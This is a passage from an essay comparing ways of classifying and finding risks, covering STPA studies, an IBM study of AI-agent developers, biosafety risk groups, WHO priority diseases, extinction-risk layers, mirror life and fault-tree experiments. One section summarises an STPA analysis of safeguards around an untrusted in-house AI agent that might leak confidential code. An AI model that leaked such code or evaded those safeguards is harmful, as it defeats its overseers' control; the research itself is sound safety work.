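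Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) came closer to doing so in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups and asked them to identify safety requirements for software. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning.

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
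|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students reported about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23 per cent longer, so part of STPA's lead comes from the extra time. The shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, so unless the techniques had no requirements in common, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement once for each technique that produced it. The figures therefore show which technique produced the most requirements, but not how many the techniques had in common or what all three missed. Most of the students were new to safety analysis, so experienced engineers might get different results.

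Counts are even harder to interpret when the methods count different things. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 suitable studies, of which 75 per cent used FMEA and 10 per cent used STPA. One study from 2016 used both methods on the same kind of treatment. Its FMEA listed 132 failure modes, and its STPA listed 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios that could cause them. A failure mode might correspond to several scenarios or to none, so these numbers don't show which analysis was more thorough.

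The review also mentions a useful rule from a task group of American medical physicists, which recommended that analysts ignore existing quality checks while they look for risks. This rule prevents a team from omitting a danger just because it trusts a check that may not be working. A HAZOP team can make that mistake when it dismisses a double failure.

There are few good comparisons of hazard analysis methods. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) says it is difficult to assess whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard, and that the necessary studies are hard to conduct. The existing studies are small, and I think they support using a second method or a second team more strongly than they support any particular method. Potts and colleagues likewise recommend combining several methods with records of past incidents.

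### STPA applied to AI

Early hazard analysis of AI dealt with systems built for limited tasks. Mylius reports that in 2024 Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used case studies of such systems to show how the unsafe control actions that STPA identifies can lead to losses. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extended the method to cover how developers build a machine learning system as well as how it runs. When the extension's inventors compared the two versions, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version did, but the extended version was more complex and took longer.

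Mylius examined how AI companies identify risks from their most capable models. The companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius found no systematic method described in them. To try one out, Mylius applied it to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) that other researchers had sketched. The case concerns an AI agent that a company uses for its own research but does not fully trust, and the safeguards meant to stop the agent from leaking confidential code.

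Mylius listed 18 hazards, chose one, and explored four unsafe control actions that could lead to it. Their causes included software faults, human weaknesses and organisational problems. In one scenario, staff notice a leak but delay shutting down the agent because managers want urgent work finished and the security team has no authority to overrule them. Someone who looked only for defects in the AI agent or its monitoring software could easily miss this scenario. It resembles the Uber crash described earlier, where commercial pressure led engineers to disable a working brake.

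The demonstration shows that STPA can find causes of this kind, but it does not show that STPA finds more than other methods. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team examined the same system without STPA. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

Mylius suggests that companies use STPA to check the coverage of their existing practices, starting with a small trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat and compare the results with the company's existing list. This need not take much staff time. Two Google engineers who worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services found defects that Google, had it known of them earlier, could probably have fixed in time to prevent at least four major incidents.

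Such a trial would be a good test of Anthropic's claim that the eight routes to catastrophe it had examined were enough. If analysts who had not seen the eight used STPA and found the same ones, that would be some evidence for the claim. Finding a ninth would refute it, or at least give Anthropic another route to add.

The result would still depend on which losses the analysts started from. Mylius listed six for the demonstration, all of them losses to the AI company: stolen intellectual property, less productive research, a damaged reputation, financial loss, legal trouble and loss of the ability to operate. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security.

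Analysts in medicine have started from a broader list of losses. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a form of radiotherapy published in January 2026, includes harm to patients, staff and visitors among its losses. One of its hazards is that adapting the treatment does not improve the patient's outcome or quality of life, so the analysis covers a machine that works as intended but doesn't help the patient. But its losses are still limited to people in or near the department. An AI company that copied this approach would cover its users and staff, but would have to deliberately add people who lose their jobs or savings because of what many companies do together.

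### Modelling the path to a catastrophe

Another approach starts with a catastrophe and works out how it could happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this for six risks. It models each one as a hazard, an event that releases the hazard, and a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
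| Cyber offence | A model with hacking ability | A cyber attack | Damage to essential services, among other harms |
| Environmental | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive power | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything | War |

Some of the steps are outside an AI developer's control. For the environmental risk, developers could make training more efficient, while others could supply cleaner power or remove carbon from the air. A classification that covered only what developers can do would omit cleaner power and carbon removal.

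The geopolitical entry is less helpful. If almost any event could start the war, nobody can guard against the trigger, so the countermeasures have to address relations between countries. Naming the hazard at least makes this clear.

Pathway modelling is a way to study known risks, not to find unknown ones. Its author, Ze Shen Chin, chose the six risks because they were already widely discussed, and states that neither the list nor the single scenario given for each risk is exhaustive. The models aren't quantitative, so readers can't use them to tell which path is most likely or which countermeasure would help most. The paper recommends STPA for risks that arise from complex interactions.

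### What developers of AI agents do

These analyses show what a method can find when the person using it wants to test it. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary product teams in *The Perils of Agency*. They interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team, who were building AI agents for purposes such as customer support.

Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram, which has a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and protective controls between the event and the consequences. If the event is a train door opening at speed, a lock that engages when the train moves is a preventive control and a handrail beside the door is a protective one. A path with no control is as easy to spot as an empty safeguards column in a HAZOP.

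Lee and colleagues asked each developer to diagram a risk that the team had already tried to mitigate. The diagrams are therefore good evidence about weak controls, but they provide little evidence about risks that nobody had tried to control.

Thirteen of the 35 told the interviewers that mature controls for agents did not exist yet, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the control was itself an AI model. One described adding an AI checker as "introducing another point of failure". The checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent, so their failures may not be independent.

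Many developers responded by making their agents less capable of acting freely:

- Fifteen fixed some of the agent's steps or outputs in advance. One team replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.
- Eight restricted the tools that the agent could use, or how it could use them.
- Seven required a person to approve or revise what the agent did.
- Five gave the agent easier or narrower goals.

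This fits ISO/IEC's advice to remove hazards before relying on guards, but it makes the product less appealing to customers, who want agents that can act by themselves. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is", one developer said. Another, who had added a disclaimer about possible errors, called it "just giving up".

When the developers ranked risks, some gave higher priority to those with poorly understood mitigations and lower priority to those that looked easy to fix. One ranked leaks of confidential data highly because nobody yet fully understood how to prevent them. This goes against the idea that people neglect a risk because they can't mitigate it.

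But a leak of confidential data would also be a disaster for the product. The developers mostly judged risks by whether they threatened the agent's performance, its users' trust, legal compliance or the business. They paid much less attention to wider harms such as job losses. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "organizational entry points" for raising such harms. The attention these teams gave a risk seems to have depended more on whom it would hurt than on whether anyone had a countermeasure.

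The study covers a single company, and the developers all had experience of dealing with risks from agents, so they were probably more alert to them than most. Lee and colleagues suggest software that prompts developers to consider harms not directly linked to their product. This might lead a team to list job losses, but 15 of the developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their role. One of them, who identified as "the tech guy", dismissed regulatory concerns as "not really my concern".

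## Biosecurity classes for untreatable diseases and stages for threat pathways

Some of the IBM developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody yet knew how to control it. In biosafety this preference is a formal rule. When officials classify dangerous microbes, they count the lack of a vaccine or treatment as a reason to put a microbe in the highest class.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

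The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, sorts microbes and other biological agents into four risk groups. Its *National Institutes of Health Risk Group* defines the groups. *Risk Groups*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), adds ratings for the two lowest.

| Group | Disease in people | Prevention or treatment | Risk to an individual | Risk to the community |
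|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in healthy adults | Not part of the definition | Little or none | Little or none |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | High | Low |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | High | High |

Groups 3 and 4 both cover serious disease, but they differ in how far the disease threatens the community and whether people can usually prevent or treat it. A microbe with no remedy therefore stays in the scheme, and the lack of a remedy tends to put it in a higher group.

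The definitions combine severity with treatability, so some diseases fit none of them exactly. The common cold is rarely serious, as group 2 requires, but has no vaccine or cure. Officials have to use judgement in such cases. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* lists the factors they consider, including how the microbe spreads, which hosts it can infect, and whether effective vaccines or antibiotics exist.

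The scheme also handles unlisted microbes sensibly. Under the NIH (2019) guidelines, an agent missing from the lists for groups 2, 3 and 4 does not automatically belong in group 1. Someone has to assess it based on its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed agents. By contrast, Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk.

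Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4, but they describe the laboratory and its precautions, whereas risk groups describe the microbe. People often confuse the two. In a draft of the latest edition of its laboratory manual, the WHO blames its own earlier editions for the "misconception" that a microbe's risk group directly determines the biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. A sealed sample in a freezer is less dangerous than the same microbe in an experiment that might spray it into the air. (Anthropic's AI Safety Levels had a similar ambiguity at first.)

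Under WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, laboratories choose their precautions case by case. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the new edition covers the old biosafety levels 2 and 3 under "heightened control measures" and level 4 under "maximum containment measures".

Precautions can still influence how officials classify a microbe. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* reports that NIH withdrew its interim classification of the virus that causes COVID-19 and moved it to group 2, to align with new guidance that laboratories should handle the virus at biosafety level 2 or above. The related viruses that cause SARS and MERS stayed in group 3.

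Group 4 is a narrower category than "unmitigated risk". NIH's "preventive interventions" are measures such as vaccines, not airtight rooms or protective suits. A laboratory worker may therefore have no treatment for a group 4 virus but still be well protected from catching it. The lack of a remedy leads to stronger physical protections, such as these rooms and suits.

### The WHO's list of priority diseases

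Sealing a laboratory can't stop a disease that spreads outside it, from animals or between people. The WHO created a list of such diseases that includes only those lacking countermeasures. It published the first version in December 2015 as part of its R&D Blueprint, a programme to speed up research on drugs, vaccines and tests for epidemics.

A disease qualified for the WHO's list if its epidemic potential made it a public health risk and countermeasures against it were absent or insufficient. The 2018 version included Ebola, Marburg virus disease, Lassa fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and the experts who reviewed it called for urgent research on all of them. The WHO wrote, in a text reproduced on the disaster risk website PreventionWeb, that this was "not an exhaustive list" and that it did not show which diseases were most likely to cause the next epidemic.

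Like the WHO's "tool-deficient" group of tropical diseases, the diseases in the Blueprint lack tools, but the Blueprint calls for research to develop them. Advocates for the tropical diseases struggled to raise money. The label was probably not the only reason, since Buruli ulcer doesn't frighten distant governments the way an Ebola epidemic does.

This kind of entry rule can also miss risks, because it excludes deadly diseases that have excellent vaccines. If a vaccine stopped working, the disease would stay off the list until the next review. The WHO reduced this danger by reviewing the list in January 2017 and February 2018.

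The 2018 review added "Disease X". ECRI's *Ebola, Zika, and "Disease X"* (2018), a briefing from a healthcare safety organisation, explains that the name represents a possible serious international epidemic from a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. Disease X is a residual category, but the WHO put it on a list meant to direct research. Researchers can't develop a vaccine against an unidentified microbe, but they can prepare for one by developing vaccine methods that they can adapt quickly.

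COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. The virus was new, which fit the idea of Disease X, but it belonged to the same family as the viruses behind SARS and MERS, two diseases named on the 2018 list. In Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn*, the virologist Malik Peiris recalls that no human vaccine against any coronavirus was available before the pandemic. Listing the two diseases had therefore not produced a vaccine in time, though earlier research on them helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

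### From single diseases to pathogen families

In 2024 the WHO broadened its approach from individual diseases to whole families of pathogens. Its *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) describes how more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries reviewed 28 viral families and one core group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. A separate vaccine programme for each pathogen would be unaffordable, but researchers could study one or a few representatives of each group, known as prototype pathogens, and apply what they learn to the relatives.

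Peiris's reason to expect this to work is that many antiviral drugs act against a whole group of viruses. Richard Hatchett, head of the vaccine funder CEPI, expects research on virus families to help the world respond quickly to unknown threats as well. Researchers can therefore prepare for Disease X by studying virus families.

Clinical Services Journal's *Calls for broader research strategy to prepare for the next pandemic* explains the strategy with the image of a streetlight. The lit area contains the well-studied pathogens, and each prototype pathogen makes it larger. The dark area includes many places with great biodiversity but few resources, where novel pathogens may live and there is little monitoring. The image shows well how a list can depend on what people are already able to study.

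The expert groups worked with incomplete evidence on surveillance, transmission and severity. The full *Pathogens Prioritization* report treats the consistency of their results as support for the method. I find this only weakly reassuring, because groups that lack the same surveillance data could agree and still be wrong.

Outsiders can at least check whether the pathogens on the WHO's list receive research funding. Pandemic PACT (2025), which tracks research grants, added 19 pathogens to its database, which now covers all the high-priority pathogens and families the WHO identified. The AI frameworks include no comparable public tracker, so readers usually have to take a company's word that it is working on the risks in its research categories.

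The family approach assumes that the next dangerous pathogen will be related to one scientists already know. That assumption is reasonable for natural pathogens but less reliable for those that people might build.

### Threats as a series of stages

Biosecurity researchers can also organise their work without naming a disease. They divide the course of a possible catastrophe into stages and ask what could interrupt each one.

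The biologist Kevin Esvelt named three such stages in the title of a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, was responding to a forecast that tens of thousands of skilled people would, within a decade, be able to obtain the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. With so many people, it would no longer be enough to watch a few suspects or a few laboratories. Esvelt therefore argues for measures at every stage:

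- Delay means slowing down the development and misuse of agents that could cause a pandemic.
- Detect means building systems that reliably notice a threat.
- Defend means preventing nearly all infections.

"Defend" covers more than treatment. A good mask keeps out an airborne germ whether or not anyone has identified it, so people can prepare this sort of defence for Disease X as well as for Ebola. When no drug exists, the defences have a gap, but they still address part of the threat.

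A planner who writes the stages down can also see which ones have no measures, much as a HAZOP team can see an empty safeguards column. The method is weaker when a stage has a measure that covers only part of the threat. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but screening can miss a threat that is not on the lists.

The stages also depend on one another. Delay mainly gives people time, which is valuable if they use it to build detection and defences. Detection without any defence gives people a warning they can do little about.

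### Classifying extinction risks by the defences they defeat

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) extends this kind of reasoning to everything that might wipe out humanity and describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. An extinction risk has to get through all three, so each risk belongs to three classes, one for each layer.

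| Layer | What the classes describe | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | How the catastrophe starts | Natural; unseen, accident or malicious (a few people cause it); latent, commons or conflict (many people cause it) |
| Response | How it becomes global | Large (global from the start), leverage (one step multiplies the damage), cascading (the damage grows over many steps) |
| Resilience | How it ends humanity | Ubiquity, vector or agency (it kills everyone directly); habitat or capability (people can no longer survive in the long run) |

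A pandemic that terrorists start with an engineered virus is malicious and cascading, and it is a vector risk because people carry the virus with them. An asteroid strike that darkens the sky is natural and large, and it is a habitat risk because survivors cannot grow food.

This classification is organised around mitigations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they chose the classes to show how people could intervene, and they deliberately avoid sorting risks by natural process. They sort risks by how a defence fails, whereas Google DeepMind grouped its risks by the defence that might succeed. A risk that nobody can respond to therefore has a class, "large", and appears in the table with the others.

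Two of the classes cover dangers unknown to the people causing them. An unseen risk involves a small group, such as scientists developing a new technology. A latent risk involves a large number of people, as when builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised it damaged health. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for new dangers, and organisations in which warnings reach decision-makers. Both classes therefore come with recommended actions, even though neither identifies the next danger.

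### The arithmetic of three layers

The probability that a risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past the response, and e is the chance that it then defeats resilience. If c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.02, then p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves p.

This resembles the residual risk formula, but it does not require the safeguards to fail independently. The terms g and e are conditional probabilities, each assuming that the previous layer has already failed. If the same disaster that defeats prevention would also cripple the hospitals, g is higher. The difficulty is estimating g correctly, since nobody has records of past extinctions to work from.

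Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, to illustrate how one event can weaken defences against another. After a terrorist attack at another airport, rerouted planes crowded this one, so planes could no longer use the separate routes for taxiing and take-off that would normally have kept them apart. The attack contributed indirectly to the collision by removing this safeguard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors and give bad global governance as another example.

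Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also use the formula to decide where money should go, by asking which of the three probabilities a given budget can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because the effects would be global before anyone could react. They advise against spending on "futile responses" of this kind and would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food.

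This is good advice for an asteroid, but it could mislead a planner in other cases, because a probability near 1 can mean either that nothing will work or that nobody has tried. Work on yaws would have looked like a poor investment before researchers tested mass treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly guard against this mistake because they expect diminishing returns in each layer. Once people have taken the easy steps in one layer, further money may do more in a neglected one.

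### Avin and colleagues' three dimensions

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) also includes failed countermeasures in its classification, but as one of three dimensions. The other two are the critical system that a disaster damages and how the damage spreads around the world. For an asteroid, the failure is that people lack the technology to deflect it, the critical system is food production, and the damage spreads through a cloud of dust.

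Avin and colleagues made a grid of critical systems and spreading mechanisms and marked where eight scenarios would do damage. They found that an asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Producing food without sunlight would help against all three. They identified this shared mitigation by describing the hazards, rather than starting from it.

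A second grid uses the same two axes to show where six strategies for reducing risk would help, including asteroid deflection and limiting human contact during a pandemic. Avin and colleagues use it to find strategies that address several dangers. Because hazards and strategies have separate grids, a reader can also compare the two to find squares that contain a scenario but no strategy. These squares are the uncovered set from the first worked example. As in that example, a strategy's mark in a square does not show that the strategy would be enough.

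Avin and colleagues left the dimension for failures of prevention and mitigation out of both grids, explaining that it would split each scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that began because governments spent too little on monitoring animal disease would be separate from one that began with a laboratory accident, and the accident could in turn result from an unskilled worker, a badly run institution or weak international enforcement. They left this work to a future collaboration among experts.

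The omission matters because failures of this sort can apply to several dangers at once. Avin and colleagues cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest when it exempted Class 9 accidents from review. A grid of critical systems and spreading mechanisms cannot show that these two cases share a cause.

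Avin and colleagues also hope that researchers will find "unknown unknowns" by exploring neglected combinations in the grid. Pairing a system with a mechanism may raise a question that nobody has thought to ask, much as guide words do in a HAZOP. They accept that even a complete search would not rule out surprises.

### Mirror life

Mirror life, which Google DeepMind's plan mentions as a possible harmful invention, is a useful test of these schemes. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would have the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, so people would have to build it.

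Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Recipients of that grant were later among the 38 scientists who argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror life. In that article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write that most of them were at first sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

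Adamala and colleagues worry that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might respond poorly to mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. Many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread like an invasive species. The researchers call their analysis uncertain, but they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

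They considered several ways to make the organisms safe or to limit the damage:

| Proposed protection | Why Adamala and colleagues judged it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Designing the bacteria so that they cannot live outside a laboratory | Evolution or human error could defeat the design, and somebody else could make a version without it |
| Physical containment | Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories |
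| Mirror antibiotics, resistant crops, and viruses that attack mirror bacteria | Nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world on the scale needed |

The last row separates having a treatment from being able to stop the harm. A mirror antibiotic might cure a patient, but nobody can treat forests and wild animals with it. In a table like the one for the hypothetical AI company, mirror bacteria would get a tick for antibiotics even though most of the danger remained.

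### How the schemes would handle it

Under the risk group definitions, a lethal mirror bacterium would belong in group 4. But under NIH's guidelines, assessors also consider an unlisted agent's relationship to listed ones, so they might place a mirror copy of a harmless bacterium lower because it would look related to something in group 1. A working antibiotic might even justify moving the bacterium down to group 3. Even if everyone agreed on group 4, the usual consequence would be maximum containment, which Adamala and colleagues consider inadequate, and the scheme has no class for organisms that nobody should make.

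Mirror bacteria would fit on the WHO's list under Disease X, which stands for a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. But a mirror bacterium would have no natural family, so studying prototype pathogens would be of limited use. And the Blueprint's remedy is research into drugs and vaccines, which would protect against only part of the harm.

Avin and colleagues' grid might not have led researchers to mirror life either. Mirror life fits most obviously in the square for self-replicating things that damage the human body, which already contains pandemics. A researcher who looked for unknown dangers in the empty squares would have missed it.

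Dividing the threat into layers is more useful. Before the 2024 assessment, mirror life was largely an unseen risk in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sense. Now that scientists understand the danger, an escape would count as an accident and a deliberate release as malicious. In both cases the damage would cascade, and g, the chance that the response fails, would be high. If g is close to 1, the chance of a global catastrophe is about equal to c, the chance that prevention fails, so nearly all the protection has to come from prevention.

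Mirror life can be prevented because it cannot arise by itself. If a new virus spreads from bats to people, doctors may have no treatment, and governments cannot stop such viruses from evolving, so the sensible course is to look for a treatment and prepare hospitals. The prospects of treating mirror bacteria infections on the necessary scale are much worse, but people can avoid the danger entirely by not building the bacteria. A classification based only on whether a treatment exists would put the two threats in the same class, although they call for nearly opposite policies.

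Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that no one create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want research aimed at creating them to be forbidden and funders to refuse to support it. They would not add restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines. They think little would be lost by not creating mirror bacteria, because chemists can make the useful molecules without them.

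They also proposed open, international research on detection and on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, in case prevention fails. None of this research would require building a mirror organism. The proposal avoids the mistake of dropping a defence because it is weak, since protecting some people or crops locally would still be worthwhile even if it could not stop the spread.

### What has followed the warning

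Restraint alone is fragile because everyone has to exercise it. Suppose that 100 laboratories could one day build a mirror bacterium and that each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent a year. No laboratory has the ability yet, so Adamala and colleagues want rules that leave several difficult, expensive and slow steps in the way of anyone who tries. This is what Esvelt, one of the 38, calls "delay".

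In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who co-wrote the *Science* article reported in Think Global Health that, to their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They also described plans for conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore and for a study by the US National Academies.

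The same two authors warned that scientists' self-restraint was not enough and called for lasting policy. They did not yet know where the policy should draw the line between useful mirror molecules and the components of an organism, or how anyone would enforce it.

These questions were still open in 2026. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists who were pushing to ban or heavily restrict mirror-life research. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was proving harder than people might think, although nearly everyone agreed with the aim. Part of the difficulty is that mirror molecules may lead to better medicines, which a ban on the whole field could prevent.

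Existing rules for biotechnology may also be a poor fit. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that regulators often decide what to oversee based on an organism's identity or genetic sequence, and that cells assembled in a laboratory challenge this approach. Tucholski draws on a recent National Academies report that proposes judging such systems by their properties instead. This approach would suit mirror bacteria, whose danger comes from how they would interact with other life, not from a resemblance to any known pathogen.

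*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by RAND on 17 November 2026, reports that mirror life has still not been created. RAND's summary says scientists might be able to develop it in ten to 30 years. The guide is not a wholly independent check on the 2024 warning in *Science*, because Matthew Nicotra, one of its five authors, co-wrote both. Nearly two years after that warning, the main protection against mirror life still appears to be that nobody can make it yet and that the scientists who once wanted to have agreed not to try.

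## The fault-tree experiments on noticing missing categories

Many risk lists end with a catch-all, such as the WHO's Disease X or a box marked "other". This shows that the list is incomplete, but it helps only if readers allow for what might be missing. In the 1970s three psychologists tested whether people do this, using a list of reasons why a car might not start.

### The car that would not start

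In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a simpler version of the fault trees that Rasmussen's team drew for reactors. It had six named branches of possible causes: the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism. Each of these branches listed specific causes, such as corroded terminals for the battery. A seventh branch held "all other problems".

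*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays fell under each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

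Cars break down in the same ways whichever branches the diagram shows, so a student who saw no ignition branch should have counted ignition problems under "all other problems" and left the estimate for the battery unchanged. Students with the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 per cent of delays, ignition for 14.4, mischief for 5.1 and other problems for 7.8. Students whose tree lacked the first three of these branches should have assigned the sum of these figures, 46.8 per cent, to "all other problems", but they assigned it only 14.0 per cent.

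| Who saw the pruned tree, and what it lacked | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people allowed for everything missing | "Other" if they forgot it completely | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine branch | 7.8% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 6.0% | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

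The column for complete forgetting is calculated from the published figures. In the first row, the branches that stayed on the tree had accounted for 61.1 per cent of delays. If people forgot the removed branches and scaled the remaining ones up to 100 per cent, "other" would get 7.8 ÷ 61.1, or 12.8 per cent. The students' figure for "other" was only slightly higher. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent, exactly what complete forgetting would produce.

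The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive" as the students. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics' answer was about a third of the way from ignoring the pruned branches to allowing for them fully, while students with the same tree got about 4 per cent of the way. But the samples were small, with 16 mechanics seeing the pruned tree and 13 the full one, and those who saw the pruned tree still gave "other" less than half of what it should have had.

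In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore make the total danger look smaller and shift attention to the causes that remain on it.

### Why "other" gets too little

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, though strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers cover murders much more than strokes. Similarly, a driver may think of several faults when reading "ignition system" but none in particular when reading "all other problems".

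The students might also have given low estimates for reasons other than overlooking the missing categories. The categories are ambiguous, so a student might put some electrical faults under "battery" when there is no ignition branch. Or the student might assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and conclude that anything missing must be rare.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatened such estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem where the tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although the participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look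 like. The low figures are therefore hard to defend as sensible trust in the designer.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

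P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

A vague description usually has less support than its parts have when someone spells them out. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The car figures show how much support problems can lose when a tree no longer lists them separately. Suppose each branch's support equals its share on the full tree, and the battery, fuel and engine branches keep their combined 53.3 when the other branches are removed. For "all other problems" to get 14 per cent, its support must be about 8.7, since 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 53.3) = 0.14. The same problems had a support of 46.8 on the full tree.

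Tversky and Koehler also report that the gap between a whole and its parts is wider when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students judged frequencies, estimating how many delays in 100 each branch caused. A committee judging the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened may be more vulnerable to the error.

The number of branches also affects people's estimates. Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that these estimates lean towards giving every category an equal share. They suspect that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. An equal share is 14.3 per cent on a seven-branch tree and 25 per cent on a four-branch tree, however much "other" contains. On a tree with twenty named branches, "other" would start below 5 per cent, so adding detail to a list could make readers take its catch-all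 less seriously.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a 2003 study of this equal-shares effect with a much larger sample of 603 Americans. They considered the replication mostly successful but found weaker effects. FORRT's replication atlas lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Ding and Feldman did not repeat the car experiment, so their result supports one of the explanations for the error that Fischhoff and colleagues found but does not confirm the error's size.

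### Asking people for more causes

In 1988 Dubé-Rioux and Russo found that managers made the same mistake as the students and mechanics. Having the managers generate further causes themselves reduced the error, which fits the availability explanation, because a cause someone has just thought of is easy to remember.

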